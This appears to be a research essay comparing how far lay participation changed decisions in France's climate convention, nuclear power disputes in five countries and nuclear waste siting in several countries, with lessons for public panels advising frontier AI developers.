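France's Citizens' Convention for Climate first met in October 2019. Those implementation figures do not cover it, because the OECD's first collection ended that month. The organisers chose its 150 members by lot to match the population's demographics. The members were asked to work out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, a vote in parliament or direct regulation. They gave him 149 proposals in June 2020.

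Macron immediately rejected three of the proposals: a tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The government put many of the others into the Climate and Resilience Act of August 2021, and some into budgets and the economic recovery plan. The environment ministry then said that the government was implementing more than 100 of the proposals "partially or totally". The environmental news site Reporterre made its own count in March 2021, while the bill was still in parliament, and found that the government had taken up only about 10% of the proposals unchanged and had rejected more than half.

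So the success rate was either about 10% or more than two-thirds. Most of the difference comes from proposals that the government weakened. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, which saved many routes. The convention also wanted a tax on cars heavier than 1,400 kilograms, and the government started it at 1,800. The ministry could fairly describe both measures as partly implemented, though a member who remembered the "without filter" promise could just as fairly say it had been broken.

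Partial adoption does not fully explain the gap between the two counts, because Reporterre's total stays below half even if its altered proposals count as successes. The counts came five months apart and also differ on how much of a proposal can be dropped before it counts as rejected. A government has reason to count generously, and a campaigning news site to count strictly. Publishing separate figures for full, partial and failed implementation, as Font and colleagues did, would at least have shown readers where the counts disagreed.

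Neither count shows what would have happened without the convention. In spring 2020, before the convention delivered its final report, the government told Air France to give up short routes with a fast rail alternative in return for a financial rescue. The law extended this rule to other airlines, and the convention may have contributed to that extension. Ministers may also have imposed the original condition partly because they knew what the members were discussing, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the convention influenced it.

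In February 2021, the members gave the government's treatment of their proposals an average of 3.3 out of 10, and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring France closer to the emissions target. They had a much higher opinion of citizens' conventions as an institution. A survey of participants, the OECD's most common form of evaluation, could therefore have made the convention look like a success or a failure depending on which question the organisers published.

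### What the averages can predict for frontier AI

All of these studies are about public authorities, not private companies that ask lay people about their own products, and few of their cases involve a decision worth billions to whoever makes it. The 35% from Spain and the 76% from the OECD are therefore not estimates of how likely a frontier AI developer would be to adopt a panel's advice.

The Spanish null result on wealth and size can't show that a decision-maker's power is irrelevant, because none of the 25 municipalities compared resembles a company with investors, competitors and control over most of the relevant information. High stakes might increase lay influence, since press attention makes a refusal embarrassing, or reduce it, since the developer has more to lose by agreeing. The comparative studies offer no good way to tell which effect would be larger.

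Their findings about which proposals succeed are probably more transferable. Cost, fit with existing plans and internal support all clearly relate to what a decision-maker wants, and the same pattern appeared in Brussels. I therefore expect a panel at an AI company to get a clearer public explanation of a model's risks long before it gets a delay to a training run.

An adoption rate would not show this difference. In a town, that does little harm, because residents who get two-thirds of their proposals have most of the crossings and playgrounds they asked for and can ask again next year. The omission matters far more if an AI developer adopts every recommendation except the one to stop a dangerous release.

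The result about participatory budgets may be the most useful one for frontier AI. Proposals from these budgets did better than others, and Font and colleagues suggest this is because the council had already set the money aside for residents to distribute, and because residents often helped to oversee the spending. Small projects are also easier to deliver, which may explain part of the gap. But Macron also made a promise in advance, and he did not honour it because he kept control of everything he would have had to give up to do so.

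## What did lay people change in decisions on nuclear power?

Governments have given lay people very different amounts of power over nuclear reactors. Americans who objected to a plant could argue against its licence in a hearing. Dutch and Japanese citizens could tell their governments what they thought of nuclear power in general. In South Korea a president promised to respect a panel's recommendation on two partly built reactors, and in Austria voters could stop a finished plant. Billions were at stake in several of these decisions, so they resemble a decision about a frontier model more closely than a town's choice of playgrounds does.

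### What could American objectors contest?

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power in the United States and licensed the plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then took over licensing. A power company needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. Residents, environmental groups and state governments could apply to join the proceedings for either permit as "intervenors", who could present evidence, cross-examine witnesses and appeal. The AEC could reject their applications. In July 1974 a federal appeals court held that the AEC could require petitioners to show more than that a plant might affect their interests, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *BPI v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974).

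Once admitted, intervenors could argue that a plant broke the AEC's regulations, but they could hardly ever argue that the regulations were too weak. Narrow exceptions existed, but Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, found that no intervenor had yet qualified for one. For example, a neighbour could dispute whether a company was keeping its radioactive releases as low as it reasonably could, but could not challenge the rule that allowed a member of the public a dose of up to 0.5 rem a year.

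Taking part was also expensive. Intervenors needed lawyers and expert witnesses and had to deal with long lists of written questions. Cohen cites an estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a full challenge to a construction permit. Opponents of the Vermont Yankee plant asked for $25,000 to play a minimal part in one side issue. One appeals court refused to make a utility or its regulator pay intervenors' costs without clearer instructions from Congress, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings*.

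In 1974, the Carolina Environmental Study Group agreed to a faster kind of hearing. Without proper legal advice, it did not know that this would exclude all evidence that was not accepted fact. As a result, it could not present any of the journal articles it had collected on the effects of radiation.

### What did they win?

Steven Ebbin and Raphael Kasper spent 48 days at hearings and interviewed more than 100 people for their 1974 book *Citizens Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy*, according to a review by Duffey. Watching hearings can show how they work, but finding out who won requires counting the rulings. Cohen did this for her doctoral thesis, using 116 reactors for which companies had applied between 1966 and 1974.

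Organised private groups with lawyers took part in 45 of the 127 permit and licence cases in her sample, and nobody intervened in 29. The licensing boards dealt with the groups' objections in the construction cases as follows.

| What happened to the issue | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| The board rejected it, at once or after long consideration | 41 |
| The board ruled that it did not belong in a licensing case | 35 |
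| The board gave mixed rulings on small procedural points | 13 |
| The outcome was monitoring and testing | 7 |
| The intervenors won a minor change | 4 |
| The parties or a court settled it elsewhere | 4 |
| The intervenors won a major change | 4 |

In two of the four major changes, companies had to install cooling towers. In the third, the intervenors' study of how much electricity the region would need delayed a plant by a year. The fourth was a 1971 court victory over the Calvert Cliffs plant, which required the Atomic Energy Commission to prepare an environmental impact statement before allowing any plant to be built.

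None of the four dealt with the danger of a catastrophic accident. Intervenors raised emergency safety in 18 of the construction cases, and each time the board ruled that the issue was outside the scope of the case. Yet these cases took the longest. An uncontested application from 1966 took about 18 months to get a construction permit, and in Cohen's model a dispute about emergency safety added another 18 months. She estimated that a delay of this length raised the cost of a plant by about 16%.

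These estimates are rough. The margin of error on the delay runs from about 7 to 30 months, and most of the cost figures were the companies' own forecasts for unfinished plants. Opponents may also have chosen to fight the plants with the weakest safety case, and those plants would have taken longer anyway. But Cohen found that arguments about procedure made no measurable difference to how long the process took, which counts against the view that the intervenors were merely obstructing. She attributes the delay to a regulator that looked harder at safety when challenged and had no good way to settle how much risk of a catastrophe was acceptable.

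Delay can help people who want a reactor inspected more closely, but it is much less useful to people who don't want it built, because the company pays more and then usually builds it. By 1976, 92 of the 116 reactors had their construction permits.

### Challenging the rule instead of the reactor

Intervenors got further when they made the AEC reopen one of its regulations. In the spring of 1971 Dan Ford, who had graduated in economics the year before, found an official notice giving the public 30 days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim reactor in Plymouth, Massachusetts. He took it to the Union of Concerned Scientists, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they filed a petition a few hours before the deadline. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a sympathetic account from the early 1970s, describes what followed.

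A Chicago group fighting reactors around Lake Michigan told them about some troubling tests. If a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system has to flood the core again within a minute or so, or the fuel may melt. The AEC's computer models had predicted that the system would work, but in small-scale tests in Idaho in late 1970, escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the same break that had let out the original water. In June 1971 the AEC nevertheless issued interim rules for emergency cooling that every reactor already running or up for a licence could meet.

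Boston Edison, which owned Pilgrim, responded to the Union's challenge by pointing out that the plant complied with the interim rules, a strong reply under the AEC's procedures. But other intervenors were raising the same issue elsewhere, and in December 1971 the board for the Indian Point 2 reactor, up the Hudson from New York City, told the AEC it had serious questions about whether the rules were valid. To avoid fighting the point plant by plant, the AEC called national hearings. It first proposed making them only advisory. After negotiating with a coalition of environmental groups, it agreed to base its ruling on the evidence in the hearing record, but it still denied the groups the right to summon documents and witnesses.

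The coalition then threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and the AEC released many of its internal memos, which showed that its own specialists had similar doubts. Two of them, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had objected in writing to the whole logic of the interim rules four weeks before the AEC adopted them. P. L. Rittenhouse, who had studied how fuel rods fail until the AEC cancelled the work, read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his concerns. Industry lawyers tried to exclude Ford because he had never studied physics at college. The board let him stay provisionally, and he later questioned the AEC's head of reactor development, who could not recall which documents he had relied on.

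At the end of 1973 the AEC issued its final rule, which, among other changes, lowered the highest permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. So the decision changed, although the reactors kept running. Some of the credit belongs to the engineers, and the AEC's own advisory committee had been asking for realistic tests for years. But the AEC had ignored these people when they objected in private, and there is little reason to think it would have listened the second time without a public hearing. Two of the dissenters lost their posts for objecting, Rosen in January 1972 and a safety manager at the Idaho laboratory after he testified.

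The members of the Union of Concerned Scientists were outsiders to reactor engineering, but several were physicists who could check the Atomic Energy Commission's calculations. The civilian reactor programme had been unclassified for years, so the group's Daniel Ford could collect the reports they needed. AI developers keep most of the comparable material confidential, so a group with equally able members would have far less to check.

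### A seat at the clean-up of Three Mile Island

In March 1979 the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a twelve-member panel, including local residents, officials and scientists, to advise it on the clean-up. The panel met 78 times before it disbanded in 1993. It held public meetings near the plant and regularly met the commissioners in Washington, which gave it far better access than an ordinary intervenor could expect.

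The panel gave residents a permanent seat, but its mandate covered only the decontamination of Unit 2. Hardly anyone opposed cleaning up a wrecked reactor, so members could argue about the method, the pace and the money, but they had no project to refuse. The area was divided over whether the undamaged Unit 1 should run again, and on that question residents had only a non-binding vote. In 1982, people in three nearby counties opposed the restart by about two to one, but the commission authorised it in 1985.

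### Two governments that asked for advice

Under pressure from the environmental movement, the Dutch government asked the whole country for its opinion on energy policy in a Broad Societal Discussion, with nuclear power as the main issue (Kernenergie in Nederland, *Brede Maatschappelijke Discussie*). *The dynamics of public opinion on nuclear power* (Mulder, 2012) dates the whole exercise from 1980 to 1985.

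The government made clear from the start that it thought the country needed three more nuclear plants, and it had suggested sites for some of them. According to *The government makes the first move towards the BMD*, the discussion would test this proposal, and government and parliament would decide in early 1984. The plan excluded existing plants from the discussion. This was a fairly honest way to begin, since everyone could see what the government would do if nobody objected. It also provides a record of the government's earlier intentions, which researchers usually lack when they try to measure influence.

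Besides holding local meetings, the organisers commissioned a large opinion survey in 1983. Respondents received information about coal, gas, oil, wind, nuclear power and energy saving before judging each one, according to the archive record of *Brede maatschappelijke discussie 1983*. They were also asked how much influence they expected the discussion to have.

In February 1983, van der Geest (1983) predicted in an economics weekly that everything might stay as it was. He wrote that lower forecasts of energy use had weakened the case for new plants, and that the recession had weakened the movement to close the old ones. The final report in 1984 found that most people opposed new plants, but in 1985 the government decided to build at least two.

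The Dutch discussion therefore fails the first test, and it also fails the third if that test requires some compliance and not just an answer. But it is a poor example of co-optation, because opponents of nuclear power gained an official finding that most of the country agreed with them, and they were free to use it. The discussion probably made the government's decision harder to defend.

In the summer of 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident, Japan's government asked the public what share of electricity nuclear power should supply in 2030. It offered three options: none, 15%, or 20–25%. It held hearings, invited written comments, and commissioned a deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they study and discuss a subject. Among the poll's 285 participants, support for the zero option rose from about a third to nearly half after a weekend of discussion.

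In September the government announced that it would aim for zero nuclear power in the 2030s. This was later than the zero option had proposed, and the cabinet avoided formally adopting the full strategy after businesses objected. The poll may have pushed ministers towards the target, but most of the written comments had also demanded zero, and huge crowds were demonstrating outside the prime minister's office every week. Because all this pressure was in the same direction, there is no good way to isolate the influence of the poll's 285 participants.

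### South Korea's 471 citizens

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to halt work on two reactors near Busan, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The work was 29.5% complete and had already cost 1,600 billion won ($1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International. Moon handed the question to an independent commission and said he would respect whatever it recommended, as Aju Daily reported. The builder stopped work for three months in the meantime, which was expected to cost another 100 billion won, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

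The commission first interviewed 20,006 people by telephone, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. Participedia, a database of participation cases, describes the next steps. The organisers invited 500 people, of whom 478 came to an orientation day in September. They received a 70-page sourcebook in which the two sides had each written a chapter. After a final three-day session in October, 471 of them voted.

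The result was 59.5% for finishing the reactors and 40.5% for stopping them, a larger gap than many had expected. Jung (2017), in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, quotes the commission's head as saying that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their minds. Moon ordered the work to resume. He also asked the people who had voted for his pledge to accept the outcome, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*.

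This result is much better on the four tests than the Dutch or Japanese one. Panel members could reject the project, and the president had committed in advance to follow their answer. He did so even though it contradicted his own election promise. His commitment was not legally binding, so he could have broken it, as Macron later did with his in France. But that would have been embarrassing, because the commission had asked a question with only two answers and everyone could see which one had won. A government that receives 149 proposals can more easily claim to have mostly complied.

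A less flattering explanation is that Moon may have begun to regret his pledge to cancel the reactors, and the panel gave him an excuse to drop it. Cancelling them would have meant writing off $1.4 billion and disappointing a region that wanted the jobs. Only private papers or frank memoirs could settle whether he had changed his mind. But the panel could just as well have voted to cancel, which would have left him without an excuse.

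The framing drew objections from both sides. Opponents of nuclear power could complain that the panel had to choose between finishing the reactors and wasting the money already spent on them. Panel members might have answered differently before construction began, since in the final survey 53.2% wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to keep its share and 9.7% wanted to increase it, according to Power Magazine. Supporters of nuclear power disputed the survey result, arguing that the panel had spent most of its time on two reactors and had hardly discussed national policy. They also suspected that the closing presentation by the campaign against the reactors had swayed people just before they filled in the survey.

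Both complaints are reasonable. The first means that 59.5% should not be read as general approval of nuclear power, and the second means that 53.2% is a weaker basis for a phase-out than it looks. The government resumed construction and kept its policy of reducing nuclear power, using the panel's figures to justify both decisions.

### Austria's binding vote

In November 1978, Austria's government held a referendum on whether to open the country's first nuclear power plant, which was already finished at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Parliament had passed a law allowing the plant to operate, but it could take effect only if voters approved it. Voters rejected the law by 50.5% to 49.5%, a difference of about 30,000 votes, and the plant never opened.

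Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had supported the plant and expected to win the vote. Without the vote, the decision would almost certainly have been different, which makes Austria by far the clearest case of lay influence here. Because a completed power station stood idle, the influence is clear without counting recommendations.

Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some Austrians who supported opposition parties may have voted no even though they didn't mind the reactor. The result was so close that a small number of such votes would have been enough to decide it. The South Korean panel was probably better informed, and it had less to gain by humiliating the head of government. Unlike the Austrian voters, though, its members depended on a president keeping his promise.

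### Did the results survive a change of government?

Influence that lasts only until the next election is worth less to people who live with a technology for decades. The four national decisions differed greatly in how long they lasted.

| Country | What the public said | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No to new plants | The Chernobyl accident in 1986 stopped the government's plans; a later government revived the idea of new plants in the 2020s |
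| Japan | Growing support for zero | The Liberal Democratic Party won the election of December 2012 and dropped the target; its 2014 energy plan kept nuclear power as an important source of electricity |
| South Korea | Finish two reactors, but reduce nuclear power overall | Building continued; a new president abandoned the phase-out in 2022 |
| Austria | No to opening the plant | Parliament banned nuclear power in December 1978 and put the ban into constitutional law in 1999 |

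Dutch opponents of new nuclear plants got what they wanted only after the Chernobyl reactor exploded. The Broad Societal Discussion had at most helped to delay the decision until then, though someone who looked only at the policy of 1987 could easily credit it with a victory.

Japan's target was easier to abandon because the outgoing cabinet had never made it law. The new government had also won an election, and it could reasonably say that the votes of millions counted for more than a weekend poll of 285 people. People who chose the party for its economic policy had not necessarily voted for nuclear power, which weakens that argument, but an advisory panel can't stop a government from making it.

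The same South Korean panel gave both answers on the same weekend, but only its decision to finish the reactors lasted. Every month of building made the reactors more expensive to stop, so that decision soon needed no defenders. Any new government could drop the panel's other recommendation, to rely less on nuclear power. A panel that votes to go ahead with a project can thus expect its decision to last longer than one that votes for restraint. Austria's refusal lasted because parliament made it law within weeks of the vote.

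## What did local communities gain in the siting of nuclear waste?

Austrians avoided having a nuclear reactor by voting against it, but voters can't avoid nuclear waste in the same way because it already exists. Spent fuel remains dangerous for more than 100,000 years, and most countries that have it plan to bury it several hundred metres down in a permanent store, called a repository. If a town refuses a repository, the waste stays where it is, usually in a pool or cask beside a reactor elsewhere, and the agency looks for another town.

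Towns have some bargaining power because an agency that needs a particular stretch of rock has to deal with the people who live on top of it. Lay people may not have this advantage with AI.

### Why did waste agencies start asking?

For decades, waste agencies looked for suitable rock, picked a site and then told the residents. *The participatory turn in radioactive waste management* (Bergmans, Kos and colleagues, 2014) traces local resistance in most Western countries to the early 1970s. By the mid-1990s many national programmes had stalled. At Kynnefjäll in western Sweden, residents kept watch from a hut for almost twenty years to stop test drilling. In 1997 the British government refused the waste company Nirex permission to build an underground laboratory near Sellafield in Cumbria, where the country stores the bulk of its most hazardous waste.

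Belgium's failure was the most complete. The country dumped low-level waste at sea until the early 1980s, after which its waste agency, ONDRAF/NIRAS, needed a site on land. In 1994 the agency published a list of 98 zones that looked suitable for a surface repository, and every local council on the list refused. In *Local Partnerships*, an account written partly by agency staff, Hooft, Bergmans and colleagues (2002) admit that the agency had believed, "maybe rather naively", that residents would accept a site once experts had shown it to be technically sound.

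The agencies turned to consent because they had run out of other ways to get a site. Critics have pointed out that this also moved the argument from national politics, where people could question nuclear power itself, to a few towns, where the only question was whether to host a waste store. The disposal method was rarely open to discussion. The US National Academy of Sciences had judged geological disposal the safest method for high-level waste in 1957, decades before agencies sought consent from towns.

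Communities can gain from a self-interested offer, because an agency that can't proceed without their consent can be made to give something in return. Two European research projects of the 2000s looked at what communities got. One of them, CARL, compared Belgium, Slovenia, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Its final report, *Wanting the Unwanted* (Bergmans, Elam and colleagues), concluded that none of the four had reached full power-sharing. Communities gave advice and had some say in how a project was carried out, but in most cases they had no part in the key decisions.

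COWAM 2 brought together people from affected communities, mainly in France, Spain and Britain. According to COWAM 2's *Influence of Local Actors on National Decision-Making Processes*, they wanted to know when a community should have a veto, who should fund its criticism of official policy, and how it could secure compensation. Those questions suggest checking whether communities in each country had a veto, money, independent experts, and enough time to use them.

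### Two Belgian towns and their own waste store

In January 1998 the Belgian government told ONDRAF/NIRAS to confine its search to the four existing nuclear zones and any municipality that came forward. Dessel, with about 8,500 people, and neighbouring Mol, with about 31,000, had lived with nuclear facilities since the 1950s. Sociologists at the University of Antwerp devised a new kind of body for the two towns, the local partnership. One researcher spoke to more than 200 people there before the partnerships started, Dessel's in September 1999 and Mol's in February 2000.

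Each partnership had a general assembly of local political parties, businesses, clubs and environmental groups. The agency held one of 29 seats in Dessel and one of 36 in Mol. Roughly 60 people in each town joined four working groups, on design and location, environment and health, safety, and local development. Apart from a few advisers from the agency and the university, they were local and unpaid. Average attendance at meetings was just over 60%.

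The agency paid for all this but did not control the spending. Each partnership had an annual budget for staff, site visits, studies and experts of its own choosing. Dessel hired a geology professor for six months to look for flaws in the agency's design. Hooft and colleagues concede that independent experts were hard to find, because most nuclear experts work for nuclear organisations. The agency had allowed two years for the work, but by 2002 the partnerships had extended it to four.

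The agency and the elected municipal council also limited what the residents could do. The agency could veto any design it considered technically unworkable, and the council made the final decision on whether to volunteer.

Residents changed the design of the store. The agency's engineers wanted one that would stay safe without anybody looking after it, but local members of the partnerships put more trust in one that people could check and repair. They got a space underneath the concrete modules where staff could look for leaks. The nuclear regulator, FANC, had refused to join the discussions so that it could later judge the design impartially. Its first safety assessment used only its existing criteria and, according to Bergmans and colleagues, ignored the features that residents thought essential. Although FANC was the licensing body, nobody had obliged it to consider the residents' views.

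The towns also won benefits outside the repository. Dessel council made a visitor centre and route one of its conditions, according to Vlaams Bouwmeester's *Dessel*. The towns also required a local development fund.

A third partnership, covering Fleurus and Farciennes in the south, also advised its councils that a repository was feasible, but neither municipality became a candidate. The agency had paid for that partnership too, so this is good evidence that the right to refuse was real. Dessel and Mol both volunteered, and in June 2006 the government chose Dessel. It relied largely on the partnerships' reports, but it also used criteria, including the size of the terrain, that the agency's director general had raised in a confidential note.

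### More democratic and harder to oppose

Dries Dingenen and Anne Bergmans, who have both worked inside the Belgian project, call public participation there a "double bind" because it can democratise a decision while reinforcing the status quo. Dessel's history supports both claims. Residents got staff, documents and a lasting place in the project, which few neighbours of industrial plants have. But once the site was settled, the agency took back the initiative, and the partnerships turned to monitoring a project they had helped to create. A newcomer who opposes the repository altogether has to argue with neighbours who spent their evenings improving it for years.

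The arrangement also covered only short-lived waste, which loses most of its radioactivity within about 300 years. By 2014 Belgium had taken only preliminary steps towards involving the public in the same way in decisions about spent fuel, which is far more dangerous.

A public consultation in Dessel in February 2020 about a new waste storage building attracted 18 people, only two of whom were simply interested citizens. Residents who stayed away may have left the matter to the partnership or lost interest after twenty years, but the agency could easily take their absence for agreement.

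Slovenia copied the Belgian model with less success. Two municipalities beside the country's only nuclear plant set up partnerships, but local politicians controlled them, and the promise of compensation caused new quarrels. The Krško partnership closed as soon as the site was official, so participants lost their forum once the agency had its location.

### Sweden paid the critics

Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, belongs to the firms that run the reactors. In 1992 it began inviting municipalities to volunteer for feasibility studies, and each could drop out afterwards. Voters in the northern municipalities of Storuman and Malå voted to drop out in local referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left. By 2001 SKB had studied eight municipalities and narrowed the choice to Oskarshamn and Östhammar, both of which already had reactors. In 2009 it picked Forsmark, in Östhammar, as the site.

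Under Swedish law, the government needs the approval of the host municipality's council for a repository. It can override a refusal only if the project is exceptionally important to the country and no better site is available. Other towns along the same coast have no veto.

The municipal councils considered jobs, services and the town's reputation, while SKB dealt with rock and safety. Both sides seem to have found this division sensible. But during those years SKB stopped looking for the best possible rock and began looking for rock that was good enough. Bergmans and colleagues point out that this change was partly a judgement about which towns would agree, and SKB made it alone.

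The challenge to the engineering came from environmental groups, funded partly by the industry. Nuclear companies pay a fee into a state-run Nuclear Waste Fund for every unit of electricity they generate. From the mid-2000s, environmental organisations could get grants from the fund to examine the repository plans. The Swedish Society for Nature Conservation and its allies set up a small office, MKG, to do so. The grants came to a few million kronor a year, which was tiny compared with SKB's research budget but enough to employ people who could read the research.

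SKB plans to put spent fuel in copper canisters with five-centimetre walls, pack them in clay and bury them about 500 metres down in granite. The groundwater there contains almost no oxygen, and the safety case depends on copper corroding extremely slowly in such water. In 2007 Peter Szakálos, Gunnar Hultquist and colleagues at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm reported that copper corrodes even in pure water without oxygen. If corrosion continued at the rate they feared, canisters could fail long before the fuel was harmless. Other laboratories, some funded by SKB, could not reproduce the result or found an effect too small to matter.

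MKG, which had not discovered the problem and could not settle it, demanded data, pressed SKB to dig up copper samples that had been in SKB's underground laboratory for years, and kept raising the matter with the authorities. In autumn 2017, a Land and Environment Court heard the application over several weeks, and the critics took part.

In January 2018 the court advised the government not to approve the repository unless SKB produced better evidence about the canister. It listed five uncertainties, including corrosion in oxygen-free water and the effects of sulphide and radiation on the copper. The radiation safety authority recommended approval on the same day. Östhammar cancelled a referendum planned for March. SKB submitted more research in 2019, which satisfied the authority. Östhammar's council voted yes in October 2020, and the government approved the project in January 2022. Construction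 began in 2025.

The critics did not stop the repository or get the copper canister replaced. They probably helped bring about the court's opinion, the additional research and some of the four-year delay. The scientists had published their doubts without MKG, but the court could weigh those doubts only if someone kept presenting them. Supporters of the repository could answer that the court gave too much credit to a minority view that the specialist regulator had examined and rejected. Even if they are right, the government approved the canister after an open debate about its weakest point.

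Finland offers a rough comparison because it uses practically the same canister. No Finnish court delayed the project over doubts about copper, and the Finnish repository will open first. MKG's grants can't explain all of the difference, since Finland has no equivalent step in which an environmental court advises the government. But the comparison does show that the same technical doubt can have much more influence in one country than in another. The grants don't seem to have made the Swedish groups more compliant, as they kept criticising the canister after the government had approved it.

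### Finland's strong veto and weak opposition

Finland is the usual example of successful nuclear waste siting because of Onkalo, its repository on the island of Olkiluoto. *The nuclear waste repository in Finland designed to outlast modern civilisation* (Bass and Kwan, 2026) reported in November that the repository was about to begin operations. Planning took four and a half decades, according to Hindustan Times' *Finland has a fix for nuclear waste*.

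The host municipality, Eurajoki, was in a stronger position on paper than any Swedish or Belgian town, because Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gives host municipalities a veto that the government can't override. Before choosing the site, the waste company Posiva also ran a two-year environmental assessment with public hearings, workshops, focus groups, exhibitions and bus trips. Eurajoki's council accepted the repository by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000, and parliament ratified the decision by 159 to 3 in May 2001.

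Much less came out of the assessment. The ministry made Posiva consider alternatives to burial, including doing nothing, which Posiva did briefly. The government's decision left out many of the critical comments. The only concrete change was a requirement that future generations be able to retrieve the waste, and this hardly altered Posiva's design.

*Factors Affecting the Influence of Local Movements and Non-Governmental Organisations*, a thesis based on 19 interviews in Finland and six in the Netherlands, examines why citizen groups had so little effect. Technical experts dominated the discussion, the timetable was fixed in advance, and the groups lacked the money and credibility to build an alliance as strong as the one in favour. Because the thesis starts from the premise that the groups lacked influence, it was unlikely to find that they had any. But the assessment's meagre results also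 indicate that they had little.

The two accounts of Finland are compatible if we consider the council and the citizen groups separately. The council held the veto and used it to bargain. In 1999 Posiva agreed to rent a manor house that the municipality was using as an old people's home, and to lend the municipality money for a new home. The council therefore influenced what the town received, but local opponents had almost no say in what Posiva built.

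COWAM 2 found a similar gap in Dunkirk while France was drafting a law on industrial hazards. Parliament took up several points from hearings in the town, but lobbying by local environmental groups had very little effect on the debates.

Eurajoki's bargaining position was also weaker than its legal right to refuse would suggest, because Loviisa, Finland's other nuclear town, was another possible host. If two towns are willing to host, neither can demand much in return.

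### Britain asked the country first and the county last

The British government began in 2003 by asking a national committee, the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM), to review every option, including those that earlier bodies had ruled out. Over three years the committee heard from more than 5,000 people through citizens' panels, discussion groups, a schools project and meetings around nuclear sites. Specialists scored the shortlisted options, and the members compared the scores with conclusions from a broader discussion that included ethics and public views. One member resigned, complaining that the committee neglected existing science.

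In July 2006 CoRWM recommended deep burial as the best available approach, with safe storage in the meantime and more research into the remaining uncertainties. It also said communities should take part voluntarily, receive a package of benefits and be free to withdraw until a late stage. The public discussions probably made the most difference to these terms for communities, since the right to withdraw was new to British policy, while burial had been preferred for decades.

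The government accepted CoRWM's recommendations. Ministers wanted new reactors, and they soon cited the committee's work as proof that the waste problem had a solution. CoRWM had tried to prevent this. It had considered only waste from the existing programme, and had said explicitly that its advice was neither a green nor a red light for new building. People who had come to discuss existing waste found that the government was using their work to justify producing more. By critics' definition of co-optation, this is the clearest case in the five countries.

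In Cumbria, Copeland and Allerdale borough councils and the county council volunteered for talks, and all three had to agree before the search could go further. In a 2012 poll, 68% of Copeland's residents were in favour. On 30 January 2013 both boroughs voted to continue, but the county's cabinet voted against by 7 to 3, which stopped the search that day. The cabinet doubted the geology, feared for the Lake District's reputation and objected that the law did not guarantee the right to withdraw.

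The county used its veto and the government honoured it, but this was not clearly a victory for local people. The residents nearest the likely site, many of whom depended on Sellafield for work, lost to a council that mostly represented people living further away. The fairness of a right of refusal depends on where the boundary is drawn around the people who hold it.

The government restarted the search in 2018 and offered each participating community up to £1 million a year, rising to £2.5 million once deep drilling began. East Riding of Yorkshire withdrew in 2024, within weeks of the public announcement, and Lincolnshire has also withdrawn. Only parts of west Cumbria remain (Cooper, 2026, *What next for UK’s nuclear waste disposal plans?*). The agency is now looking at rock beneath the seabed, with land near Seascale and Haverigg for the surface works, and cannot build without a test of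 public support. It hopes to open the site in the 2050s, at a cost of between £20 billion and £53 billion. Putting the existing waste underground could take until 2150 (Cavanagh, 2026, *Uncertainty over West Cumbria nuclear waste plan continues*).

*Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks* (Cavanagh, 2026) reports that environmental groups left the partnership in South Copeland in July 2026. They are now free to campaign from outside, but the partnership will carry on with fewer members who object.

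### Canada needed two answers

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), funded by the producers of the waste, invited communities to come forward in 2010, and 22 did. On 28 November 2024 it chose a site in north-western Ontario between the township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. It had promised to build only where both the municipality and the First Nation agreed. This was its own policy, though Canadian governments also have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples about decisions that affect their rights.

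Ignace, a Canadian township of about 1,200 people, held an advisory vote in April 2024 on hosting a nuclear waste site. Of those who voted, 77% were in favour, and the council agreed in July. The township's hosting agreement is worth about C$170 million over some 80 years. The site is roughly 40 kilometres away, outside the township's boundaries.

Wabigoon Lake's members gave more limited consent when they voted in November. They agreed to let NWMO study the site in detail, but the Nation said this did not amount to approval of the repository. It will run its own assessment under its own laws, which NWMO has agreed to respect. If that agreement holds, Wabigoon Lake has kept more power after the site decision than Dessel or Eurajoki did. The agreement has not yet been tested at a point when the Nation's refusal would waste years of drilling.

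Another community, Eagle Lake First Nation, thinks NWMO asked too few people. It went to court soon after the decision, arguing that the site is on its territory too.

### Which resource made the difference?

| Country | Veto | Money | Independent experts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Councils could decline to volunteer | Partnership budgets, later a local fund | Partnerships chose and paid their own | About seven years before the site decision |
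| Sweden | In law, with a narrow override | Investment for both final candidates | Environmental groups, with grants from the waste fund | 30 years from first invitations to approval |
| Finland | In law, no override | Rent, a loan and property tax | Few | Two-year assessment within a timetable set in 1983 |
| United Kingdom | By government policy | Up to £2.5 million a year per community | National committee, then local partnerships | More than 20 years so far, no site |
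| Canada | By the agency's promise | C$170 million for Ignace | Agency paid for communities' own advisers | 14 years to choose a site |

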